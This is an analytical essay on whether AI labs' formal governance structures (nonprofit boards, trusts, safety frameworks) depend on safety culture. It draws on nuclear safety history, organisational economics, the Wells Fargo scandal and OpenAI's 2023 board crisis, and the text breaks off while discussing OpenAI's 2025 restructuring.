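# Leadership, Safety Culture and Formal Governance in AI Labs

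## What the claim says, and what safety culture means

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have adopted unusual rules about who controls the company. Some let a nonprofit or a trust choose directors, and some have committees that review safety before the company releases a new system. These arrangements are meant to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. People inside and outside the labs disagree about whether they work, and a common view is that they bind a company only when its leaders and daily practice reinforce them.

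A company's governance structure is the set of formal rules on who owns it, who appoints and removes its directors and executives, and who must approve which decisions. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed it to take this form. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Many labs also have a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts.

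Suppose such a board meets a week before a release, and a test result may have crossed a line in the framework. The directors have the legal right to stop the release, but that right isn't enough. An engineer has to report the result, and a manager has to pass it on to the board. The directors have to understand it and be willing to give up revenue on evidence that is probably ambiguous. Then the executives have to carry out the order. A corporate charter can require some of these steps, but it can't ensure that people take them. Even a decision that is carried out can be reversed. OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, and he was back five days later after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025).

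### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

"Safety culture" is the usual name for whatever leads people who have the right to stop something to actually stop it. The term comes from nuclear power. In August 1986, four months after the explosion at Chernobyl, Soviet experts presented their account of the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a group of senior specialists who advise the agency's head, then wrote up the lessons.

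The plant's staff were testing electrical equipment, and because they saw the test as an electrical matter, they gave little thought to how it might affect the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), they went ahead without the required formal approval from the station's safety technology group. The operators then ran the reactor well below the power permitted by the plant's written limits and disabled automatic shutdown signals that might have interrupted the test. They started the test even though a computer readout showed that too few control rods remained in reserve.

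INSAG concluded from this that one senior member of the operations staff should hold complete authority over the safety of a plant. It also concluded that formal procedures, however well reviewed, "must be supplemented by the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'", which managers should use alongside discipline. From its first appearance, the term described an addition to formal authority rather than a replacement for it.

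The explanation of Chernobyl, the founding case for safety culture, later changed. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), INSAG used new Soviet studies to shift the emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and it described failings in how the Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety. INSAG still kept the phrase. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes an INSAG passage that traces the accident to deficient safety culture at the plant and throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations. The same diagnosis fitted both accounts, though they differed a good deal, and this should make a reader a little wary. "Bad safety culture" explains an accident only when someone can say whose habits were at fault and what those habits led people to do.

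### What the definition includes

The 1986 report did not define the term. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and their staff that ensure nuclear safety issues get the attention their importance calls for, ahead of everything else. Safety culture has two components. Management is responsible for a framework of policies, clear duties, resources and reviews. Staff at every level are responsible for responding to that framework by questioning what they are doing, taking care and telling others what they find. INSAG held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

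The advisers expected every nuclear organisation to answer that it did all this already, so they added an appendix of questions. Some concern boards and senior executives: whether the board has expertise in plant safety, whether safety is on the agenda of its formal meetings, and what standing the senior manager for safety has compared with the heads of other functions. One of the more searching questions is whether managers, when safety delays the startup of a plant, use the occasion to show that safety comes first. The same question suits an AI lab if "startup of a plant" is changed to "release of a model".

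ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), an entry in a radiological protection glossary, gives the IAEA's 2016 definition. This keeps nearly all of the earlier wording but covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants. But RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, reports that there is still no universal definition or model. It lists candidates ranging from "the way we do things around here" to a shared system of meaning through which people understand hazards.

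INSAG's definition suits a nuclear operator that wants to improve, but it is awkward for testing whether governance structures depend on culture, because it counts the framework of policies and reporting lines as part of the culture. Also, under this definition, an organisation has a safety culture only when safety gets the attention it deserves. That makes the claim that "structures work only where there is a safety culture" nearly true by definition, so hardly any case could count against it.

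A fair test of the claim needs a definition of safety culture that excludes formal rules and covers bad cultures as well as good ones. In this narrower sense, safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals. Every organisation that handles something dangerous has a safety culture, which may be strong or weak, and one can then ask what difference it makes to a board's powers.

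Safety climate differs from safety culture, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. Safety climate is what employees, surveyed at one moment, believe their managers reward and expect on safety. Two questions in INSAG's appendix illustrate the difference. One is whether staff recognise that attitude to safety matters when the company promotes managers, which a survey can answer. The other is whether anyone can name a case in which attitude to safety decided a promotion, which requires looking at what the company did. The two answers may differ. Surveys are also poor at detecting habits of mind that people do not notice in themselves. Caroline Pike, who advises nuclear experts at the IAEA, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture is powerful because it "often affects our behaviour unconsciously".

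### Schein's three levels

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most widely used account of how such habits fit into an organisation's culture. He divided culture into three levels by how easily an observer can see them.

Artefacts are on the surface. They include documents, procedures, offices, organisation charts and the way people visibly behave. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is an artefact. So are the safety reports that accompany its new models. David Robinson oversaw twelve of these reports before he resigned and published an essay criticising the company's culture, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Boards, trusts and safety committees are artefacts too. Seeing governance structures as artefacts is useful because an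 observer can learn all about an artefact and still not know what people do with it.

Stated values, which Schein called espoused values, are the level below artefacts and consist of what an organisation's members say they care about. For example, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that the company had stayed deeply anchored to research, safety and its long-term mission.

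Underlying assumptions are at the bottom, and members take them so much for granted that they seldom argue about them. OpenAI openly describes its practice of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving safeguards as problems appear in use. The practice makes sense only if failures after release will be small and slow enough for people to repair, and this belief is likely one of the company's underlying assumptions. Staff who take it for granted will tend to see a delay as a lost chance to learn. A reactor engineer starts from the opposite assumption. Outsiders can only infer whether OpenAI's staff take it for granted that failures will be repairable.

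Schein also advised observers to look for places where the artefacts conflict with the stated values, and then work out what is driving the behaviour, as quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*. People who leave AI labs sometimes point to such conflicts. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the control of highly capable AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune reports. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter of February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that he did not say specifically why he was leaving. These remarks are leads to investigate, but they come from people who chose to leave, and Sharma named no decision that anyone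 could check.

In an extreme form of the conflict, called decoupling, an organization keeps a formal policy for outsiders to see while daily work proceeds without it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a version that doesn't require bad faith. People carry out risk management activities as an end in themselves, and the activities lose their connection to reducing risk. They argue that this can happen with model audits and documentation if nobody asks how the paperwork leads to a safer outcome.

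### Three readings of the claim

People mean different things when they say that structures need culture, and evidence that would settle one version of the claim may be irrelevant to another.

Taken literally, the claim is that culture is necessary. If leaders and staff do not support a formal power to halt a release, the power goes unused or fails when someone uses it. INSAG's remark about mechanical compliance suggests the same. The strongest evidence would be two organisations with the same rules but different habits, only one of which stopped when it should have. Single cases help if the people with the right to intervene also had the information, since otherwise ignorance is enough to explain their inaction. Kroll and colleagues maintain that before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew of the hazards but, for social, political and economic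 reasons, did not act on them. This only partly supports the claim, because a board with a good safety culture may still give way when investors threaten to withdraw their money and it has no other source of funds.

A single clear case in which a rule stopped a costly release that the leaders and most of the staff wanted would refute the word "only". The weaker claim that structures hold more often when people support them could still be true. Nuclear engineering gives some reason to expect such cases. The IAEA report of 1986 notes that in modern reactors the automatic safety system overrules the operators when the plant is in serious danger. Such a system depends very little on the operators' attitudes, though it still depends a good deal on the people who design and maintain it.

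A bolder version of the claim is that good leadership can replace structures, so a lab with the right people in charge hardly needs trusts and committees. Few writers defend this outright, but calls for cultural change can suggest it. Robinson, for instance, wants the industry to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", yet in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* he also asks for layers of redundancy and careful planning, which are matters of structure. INSAG's 1991 report for the IAEA does not support the idea. It calls for strong lines of authority and independent internal units that scrutinise safety and report to senior management.

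A lab with weak formal checks that repeatedly gave up something valuable for safety, and kept doing so under a second chief executive, would be evidence that leadership and safety culture can replace formal governance. Restraint that ended when a leader left or changed his mind would be evidence against it. The Indian Express reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, answering Robinson, said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Whether such a pause counts as evidence for leadership or for formal structure depends on who ordered it, whether a written rule required it, and what the company lost by it.

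The remaining version of the claim reverses the causation, so that structures produce culture. People who have to file incident reports, and see that somebody reads them, come to think that incidents matter. INSAG held a similar view. It thought that high-level policies create the working environment and shape how individuals behave, so it wanted plants to tie bonuses to safety as well as output. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI the engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the environment, so the way to reduce errors is to change the environment. He treats a culture in which people report problems as one more control that an organisation can deliberately build.

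Evidence for this version of the claim depends on the order of events. If a lab's habits changed after its rules did, and similar labs without the new rules did not change, the rules probably caused the change. Decoupling, where a lab has a rule but its habits stay the same, would be evidence against this version. Finding strong structures and a strong safety culture together is weak evidence, because founders who already worry about safety are the most likely to set up a trust or a nonprofit board. Structures that outsiders impose are therefore more informative than those a lab designs for itself. OpenAI made its concessions in negotiations with two attorneys general, so a later change in how its staff treat safety would be harder to attribute to the founders' convictions.

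Culture can be necessary and still be produced by structures, as INSAG appears to have believed. If so, a lab could write sound rules first and expect the habits to follow, and its main danger would lie in the years before they did. If structures do nothing for culture, the effect of a careful founder's charter depends entirely on the convictions of whoever is running the company when the charter becomes hard to obey.

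## Why the legal right to decide may not decide anything

A director who votes to stop a release is using formal authority, the legal or contractual right to decide. Somebody else may have real authority, which is effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) observes that shareholders have limited control over their directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

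A formal right to decide can have no effect in four ways. The overseer may not know enough to disagree. Staff or investors may be able to leave if they dislike the decision. The rules may not cover the case. Or the company may keep a written rule while people work by other standards. Shared values help with all four problems, but with some more than others, and sometimes a better rule would help as much.

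### The overseer who doesn't know

Aghion and Tirole imagine an overseer, such as a board, and a manager who looks for projects on the overseer's behalf. There are at least three possible projects, which all look alike at first. One would bring the overseer the largest gain, B. One would bring the manager the largest private benefit, such as a better career or less work. At least one is so bad for both that neither would pick a project without knowing which was which. They can also do nothing, which is worth zero to both.

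Both then investigate. The overseer has a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The manager has a probability e of learning the same. Either can raise their own probability by working harder, but the extra effort is a burden. The parameter α (alpha) measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that the manager's favourite is also the overseer's best. If it isn't, the manager's favourite brings the overseer nothing.

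The overseer has the formal right to decide. If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because it can't hurt her and may be what she wants. If neither knows, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, the overseer can therefore expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers cases where she knows the answer, and the second covers cases where she doesn't know it and approves the manager's proposal.

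Suppose the overseer knows which option is best for her 10% of the time (E = 0.1) and the manager knows his own best option 90% of the time (e = 0.9), as might be true of part-time directors who supervise full-time executives. If her best option is worth 1 to her (B = 1) and the manager's choice has a 50% chance of matching it (α = 0.5), her expected gain is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.505. In 81% of cases she approves a proposal that she can't judge, so the manager has most of the real authority despite having no formal authority. Raising α to 0.9 increases her expected gain to 0.829, while doubling E to 0.2 increases it only to 0.56. To reach 0.829 through better information alone, she would have to know her best option about 69% of the time.

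If α stands for shared values, this is a strong argument for culture. The comparison overstates α's advantage a little, because α rose by 0.4 and E by only 0.1. When each rises by 0.1, α adds 0.081 and E adds 0.055. Shared values help most when a board knows little about what it is approving. An overseer who already knows the answer more than about 39% of the time gains more from a further step in information than from an equal rise in α.

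But α doesn't depend only on culture. Aghion and Tirole treat it as fixed, though they note that an employer might raise it through recruitment, training, career design, or rules that restrict what staff may do. Pay can have the same effect. In an extension of the model, the manager always recommends the overseer's preferred outcome if the reward for it is large enough. Some of what looks like shared values in a company may come from its formal rules.

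The worked figures also assume that everyone's effort is fixed. In the full model, an overseer who trusts the manager has less reason to check. Her gain from a little more information is proportional to 1 − αe, which falls from 0.55 to 0.19 as α goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Trust still benefits her here, since she would expect 0.81 even if she stopped checking altogether. More checking also discourages the manager from investigating, because she may overrule whatever he finds, so doubling E would give her somewhat less than 0.56.

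Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that leave the overseer knowing less:

- An overseer with many subordinates has less time for each.
- When several overseers share the gains, each has less reason to investigate, unless the cost of effort rises very steeply.
- When a rival product will soon make a project obsolete, waiting is expensive, so the overseer makes a cursory check or none. AI labs work under this kind of pressure much of the time.
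- A manager whose interests differ from the overseer's may keep back information that would help her investigate. In the simplest version he gains by sharing it only if α is greater than e. With the figures above, 0.5 against 0.9, he does better by keeping quiet.

The basic model assumes that the manager's favourite never harms the overseer, so she loses nothing by approving it blindly. If she would instead lose L from a bad match, she should approve blindly only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L. When α is 0.5, she should refuse if the possible loss exceeds the possible gain, but when α is 0.9, she should accept a possible loss of up to nine times the gain. A board that takes catastrophic risks seriously should therefore be slow to approve what it doesn't understand, even when it trusts the executives.

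An uninformed overseer also has some power because she can refuse. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can withhold approval until the manager shows her evidence that rules out the harmful projects, though she must be able to verify it. A safety rule that puts the burden of proof on the executives works this way and doesn't depend on their good will. It works badly if the evidence is ambiguous and only the executives' staff can interpret it.

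### When staff or investors can leave

In the basic model, the overseer can overrule the manager without losing him. Aghion and Tirole leave out an option to quit because she never chooses anything that leaves him worse off than doing nothing. They say the option would naturally belong in the model if her preferred project could hurt him badly. They also mention in a note that an organisation's wish to keep key people may affect who gets their way, but they don't work out either case.

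This is the model's most important omission for an AI lab. A lab consists largely of people its competitors would like to hire and computing capacity that investors pay for. If enough of those people would leave when the board overrules the chief executive, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023, even a board that knows exactly what it wants may not dare to choose it.

Another of Aghion and Tirole's formulas gives a rough idea of the effect. If the overseer gives away the right to decide altogether, her expected payoff is eαB + (1 − e)EB. The manager's preferred option goes ahead whenever he has one, and her knowledge matters only when he doesn't. If she has to give in to a threat to leave, she is in the same position, although she keeps the formal right.

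| | Overseer can overrule | A threat to leave prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, E = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.46 |
| α = 0.5, E = 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| α = 0.9, E = 0.1 | 0.829 | 0.82 |

Under such a threat, doubling the overseer's knowledge adds only 0.01, so better reports to the board, more expert directors and more frequent meetings are close to useless. Agreement between the board and the executives still keeps nearly all its value.

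A board can more easily act against a chief executive when employees share its view of the company's purpose. If they share the chief executive's view instead, his threat to leave is more serious because they will go with him. A strong culture, in the sense that everyone at the lab thinks alike, can therefore weaken the board.

### Cases the rules don't foresee

A frontier safety framework lists in advance the capabilities that require a halt. If a new system does something dangerous that isn't on the list, the directors still have the right to decide, but neither they nor the staff who would have to alert them have a rule to follow.

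The Stanford economist Kreps considered this general problem in a 1990 chapter, *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. An employer and an employee can't write a contract that covers every situation, because they can't foresee them all and even trying is expensive. The employee therefore often agrees to let a superior decide when something unexpected comes up. This makes sense only if the employee can guess how the superior will decide. Kreps proposed that companies deal with this through a simple principle that everyone knows and can apply to unforeseen cases. In his account, corporate culture is partly this principle and partly how people in the company learn it. *The Economic Efficiency of Corporate Culture* (Camerer and Vepsalainen, 1988) similarly describes culture as a set of broad, tacit rules for circumstances people could not have foreseen.

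Leaders need a reason to keep to the principle when they would gain by breaking it, and Kreps proposed reputation. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010) describe his game, in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. If they play only once, the seller gains by abusing it, so a sensible buyer refuses to trust. Repeated play gives the seller a reason to honour the trust, because abusing it could lose future business.

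Kreps added that the reputation can belong to something that outlasts any one person, such as a company's name. Someone who buys the name can later sell it at the same price, provided he hasn't abused customers' trust. Suppose honouring a customer's trust earns 1 and abusing it earns 3. Even an owner who is about to retire will honour it if the name sells for more than the extra 2 he would earn from abuse.

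In an AI lab, the leaders are in the seller's position and the staff are in the buyer's. Researchers may turn down other offers, or bring bad news to their managers, because they trust the leaders to put safety first in cases that no document covers. If the leaders visibly fail to do so, the staff will expect less of them next time and stop acting on that trust.

A norm is easier to enforce when breaches are easy to recognise. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) note in *The Value of Corporate Culture* that a court can enforce a contract only if someone can prove a breach, while colleagues can enforce a norm if they can see a breach. They infer that norms should be coarse. "We don't release a system that our own testers say is unsafe" is a better norm in this respect than "we balance benefits and risks", because almost any decision is compatible with the second.

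Reputation is also a limited deterrent. If abusing trust once gains 100 and a good reputation is worth only 2, reputation won't prevent the abuse. A release that might decide which company leads the industry could be worth more to a lab than its staff's good opinion, and its leaders would then break the principle under the same pressure that leads them to evade a formal rule. They might still keep to it if they believe it is right. Guiso and colleagues similarly distinguish Kreps's theory, in which culture changes people's incentives, from other theories, in which it changes what they want. A chief executive's long record of keeping promises in small matters doesn't show whether they kept them out of conviction or to protect their reputation.

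### Rules that stay on paper

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling, the separation of formal policy from daily work. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because regulators, funders and the public expect to see them. Following these structures strictly may get in the way of the work, so managers keep policy and work apart, avoid close inspection and trust that people are doing their jobs. A board in such a company can apply all its formal powers to documents that no longer describe what the staff do.

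If companies' official values are often decoupled from their work, a company's advertised values should reveal little about how it behaves. Guiso and colleagues tested a similar idea by reading the websites of the companies in the S&P 500 index in 2011. They found that 85% had a section on corporate values. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70%. They compared the advertised values with the companies' profits, stock market valuations and the number of class actions against them, and found no significant relation. The one exception was that customers were more satisfied with companies that advertised integrity. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), also reported that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, shared.

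Employees' opinions of their managers were more informative. The Great Place to Work Institute surveys staff at companies that apply for its annual list of the best employers. Guiso and colleagues obtained its records for 2007 to 2011, which covered 679 for-profit companies and about 410,000 full-time employees. They measured integrity by how far employees agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that "management's actions match its words", and by a similar question about honesty and ethics.

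People who like their jobs tend to give good marks on every question, which could create a false link between integrity and success. To allow for this, the researchers controlled for answers to a question that should have little to do with integrity. They ran the calculations once with a question about whether the workplace is physically safe and once with a question about whether employees feel they can be themselves. Companies whose integrity score was one standard deviation higher had a market value, relative to the cost of their assets, that was 0.19 standard deviations higher with the first control and 0.47 higher with the second. Both results were statistically significant, but the size of the effect depends on the choice of control, and the link with profit margins was significant only with the second.

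Guiso and colleagues also examined whether governance affects integrity. Employees of companies listed on a stock exchange rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private companies did. Among listed companies, neither the share of executives on the board nor a standard index of shareholders' rights was significantly related to integrity. Companies with a large shareholder scored lower, perhaps because a large owner presses managers for profits. *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), the published article, kept the main conclusions that proclaimed values appear irrelevant, that listed companies sustain integrity less well, and that traditional measures of governance make little difference.

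These results are evidence against the hope that a well-designed board will produce trustworthy management. They are weaker evidence against the more general idea that structure shapes culture, because being publicly listed is part of a company's ownership structure. The traditional measures also concern shareholders' power over managers, which is rather different from the power of a trust or nonprofit over both shareholders and managers.

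The study can't establish cause and effect. It compares companies at one point in time, so strong performance might produce a good culture instead of the other way round, as Klein (2013) objected in *Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales on Corporate Culture*. Some third factor, such as an able founder, might produce both. The companies had also volunteered for a best-employer contest, which companies with unhappy employees rarely enter. The researchers looked for companies they could observe before and after a stock market listing and found only two. Integrity fell sharply in one and rose slightly in the other. They concluded that only a field experiment could prove that integrity improves performance.

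A further difficulty for AI labs is that the outcomes are financial. Employees of a company whose leaders openly put speed first might also truthfully report that actions match words. Such integrity makes leaders' promises believable, as Kreps's theory requires, but leaders can still promise the wrong things.

Graham, Grennan and colleagues (2022), in *Corporate culture*, surveyed 1,348 executives in North America. They found that 92% believed a better culture would raise their company's value, and 84% said their company's culture needed improving. *Corporate Culture*, an article by Graham, Harvey and colleagues on the survey and related interviews, adds that executives admit to investing too little in culture, and that the interviews suggest investors contribute to this. These answers are opinions, and executives have some reason to overrate culture because they are supposed to be good at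 creating it. Their admission that they underinvest is more credible, since it doesn't flatter them. Managers who neglect culture even when they expect it to make money may well neglect a safety culture that costs money.

### Wells Fargo

MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* names the American bank Wells Fargo among companies that listed ethics or integrity as a value before a scandal. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, pressure at the bank had led thousands of employees to open as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers never authorised.

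The bank's independent directors then investigated with the help of a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes in unusual detail controls that existed but did not constrain conduct. The bank had a statement of values, an audit department, an internal investigations group and a chief risk officer, and from 2011 its board also had a risk committee.

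It also had sales targets that its retail managers called "50/50 plans", because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers ranked employees against each other on sales, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a target. As the targets became harder to reach, the share of new accounts into which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

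The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, suspected a problem by 2012. He had no power to order the retail bank to change anything, and its own risk officer reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt. When Loughlin asked Tolstedt's staff whether the targets led to poor-quality sales, they gave his committee a presentation with a lot of jargon and few numbers. After a regional manager spoke to him about the targets, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him.

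The board first heard of the sales abuses as a "noteworthy" risk in February 2014, after newspaper reports. A year later, management lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium. The board's risk committee expressly asked how many people the whole retail bank had dismissed for sales abuses, but the presentation it received in May 2015 mentioned 230 dismissals and gave no total. The retail bank had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone. The directors learned that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years only in September 2016, when it settled with the authorities.

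Much of this fits Aghion and Tirole's model. The board knew little, Tolstedt's aims differed from the board's, and she withheld information that would have helped it investigate. Wells Fargo's directors thought she and her risk officer probably wanted freedom to solve the problem on their own terms and did not mean to encourage abuse. But some people who knew the facts weren't alarmed. The bank's chief operational risk officer had long known of roughly 1,000 dismissals a year and considered the number low for a business of that size. Better reporting lines would have brought the figure to more senior people, but would not have made anyone take it seriously.

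Ignorance explains only part of the board's inaction. By October 2015 the directors had serious doubts about Tolstedt and the authority to press the chief executive to replace her, but she stayed until the following July. The directors concede that they should have been more forceful.

The directors were also judging themselves. Eleanor Bloxham, a commentator on corporate governance, argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) that their account mostly ignores the board's central role in the scandal. A firm that advises shareholders on voting recommended rejecting 12 of the bank's 15 directors (Fox Business, *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*). Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, declined to be interviewed. An inquiry into one failure also can't show how many banks with similar habits avoided a scandal.

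The directors blamed a sales culture and a habit of deferring to the heads of businesses, which staff summed up as "run it like you own it". This supports the claim that controls need culture behind them. But the deference was also part of the bank's formal structure, because risk officers reported to the managers whose risks they were supposed to check. The bank's remedies were largely structural. It abolished the sales targets and moved 4,100 risk employees out of the business units in 2016.

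The share of new accounts with real money in them had begun to recover well before that, in 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its targets and its control departments became more attentive. It passed 95% by 2016. Tolstedt was still running the retail bank for most of that time. The newspaper reports of 2013 probably had an effect too, so the change in targets can't explain all of the improvement, but employees' behaviour improved a good deal without a change of leader.

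## What happened when AI labs' ownership structures were tested

The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic wanted stronger controls than the ordinary board powers that Wells Fargo's directors had, because they expected commercial pressure to grow as AI systems became more capable. OpenAI's board, which did not answer to investors, fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years over an ownership structure with such controls, but Google never granted it. Anthropic's trust now chooses most of the company's directors, but it has had no public conflict with the company's leaders.

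### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the board's directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could dismiss a director, which gave the board a degree of formal authority that few company boards have.

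By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

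Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 500 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The number of signatories soon passed 700. They included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive the previous Friday, and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

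Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign believable. People who resign in protest usually risk their income, but these employees could expect to do the same work with the same colleagues at Microsoft. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to much of its technology, so it could have rebuilt a good part of the company outside the nonprofit's control. The directors would have kept their formal authority over OpenAI, but few employees would have remained.

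Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, replaced the other directors. But Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an independent investigation.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation under the supervision of Taylor and Summers. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed members of the old board, executives and others. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product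 safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning the main parties, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced these findings.

### Did the structure fail, or did the board use it badly?

The case against the directors is strong. They had no permanent successor ready, had not prepared Microsoft and gave employees no evidence for their accusation, although they had some. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, relying largely on material from Murati. He also described the dismissal as rushed and the board as inexperienced.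 Without that evidence, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation that nobody would explain, and both Sutskever and Murati signed the letter opposing the dismissal.

The directors gave up a power they still legally held, and no court or regulator had overruled them. On this view, a board with a clear case and some allies among the staff could have used the same structure and won.

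Toner and McCauley reached the opposite conclusion, writing in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. A better explanation would not have removed that incentive or Microsoft's offer. Toner and McCauley had an interest in blaming the structure, just as the new board had an interest in blaming the old one.

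A clearer explanation would probably have won over some employees, but probably not enough. The directors needed most of the technical staff to stay, and those people had a safe alternative and a lot of money at stake. With better preparation, the directors might have secured a negotiated departure, or at least gained time, but they could not have made the company independent of Microsoft.

The number of signatures is also weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than it appears. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked isolation at work and perhaps being left behind if the others quit. Some employees may have signed to save the company, whatever they thought of him.

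The letter's wording is more informative about OpenAI's culture. The employees complained that the directors had told the leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, because the mission was to benefit humanity, not to preserve OpenAI. But the employees cited the remark as evidence that the directors were unfit to oversee the company. Many of them seem to have taken for granted that the mission and the company's survival went together, whereas the nonprofit structure had been built on the assumption that the two could conflict. Schein placed such taken-for-granted assumptions at the deepest level of culture.

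The episode supports the view that formal power fails without support from staff. It doesn't show that shared values would have been enough, because staff also had financial reasons and a rival employer drawing them in the same direction as the culture. The board tested its power to replace an executive it no longer trusted. If WilmerHale's finding is right, the dispute wasn't about a dangerous release. But Toner has said that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was involved indirectly, because directors can't judge a release if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

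### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's investors then wanted the structure changed. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank, which led an investment of up to $40 billion in 2025, could reduce the amount if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit held shares and did charitable work.

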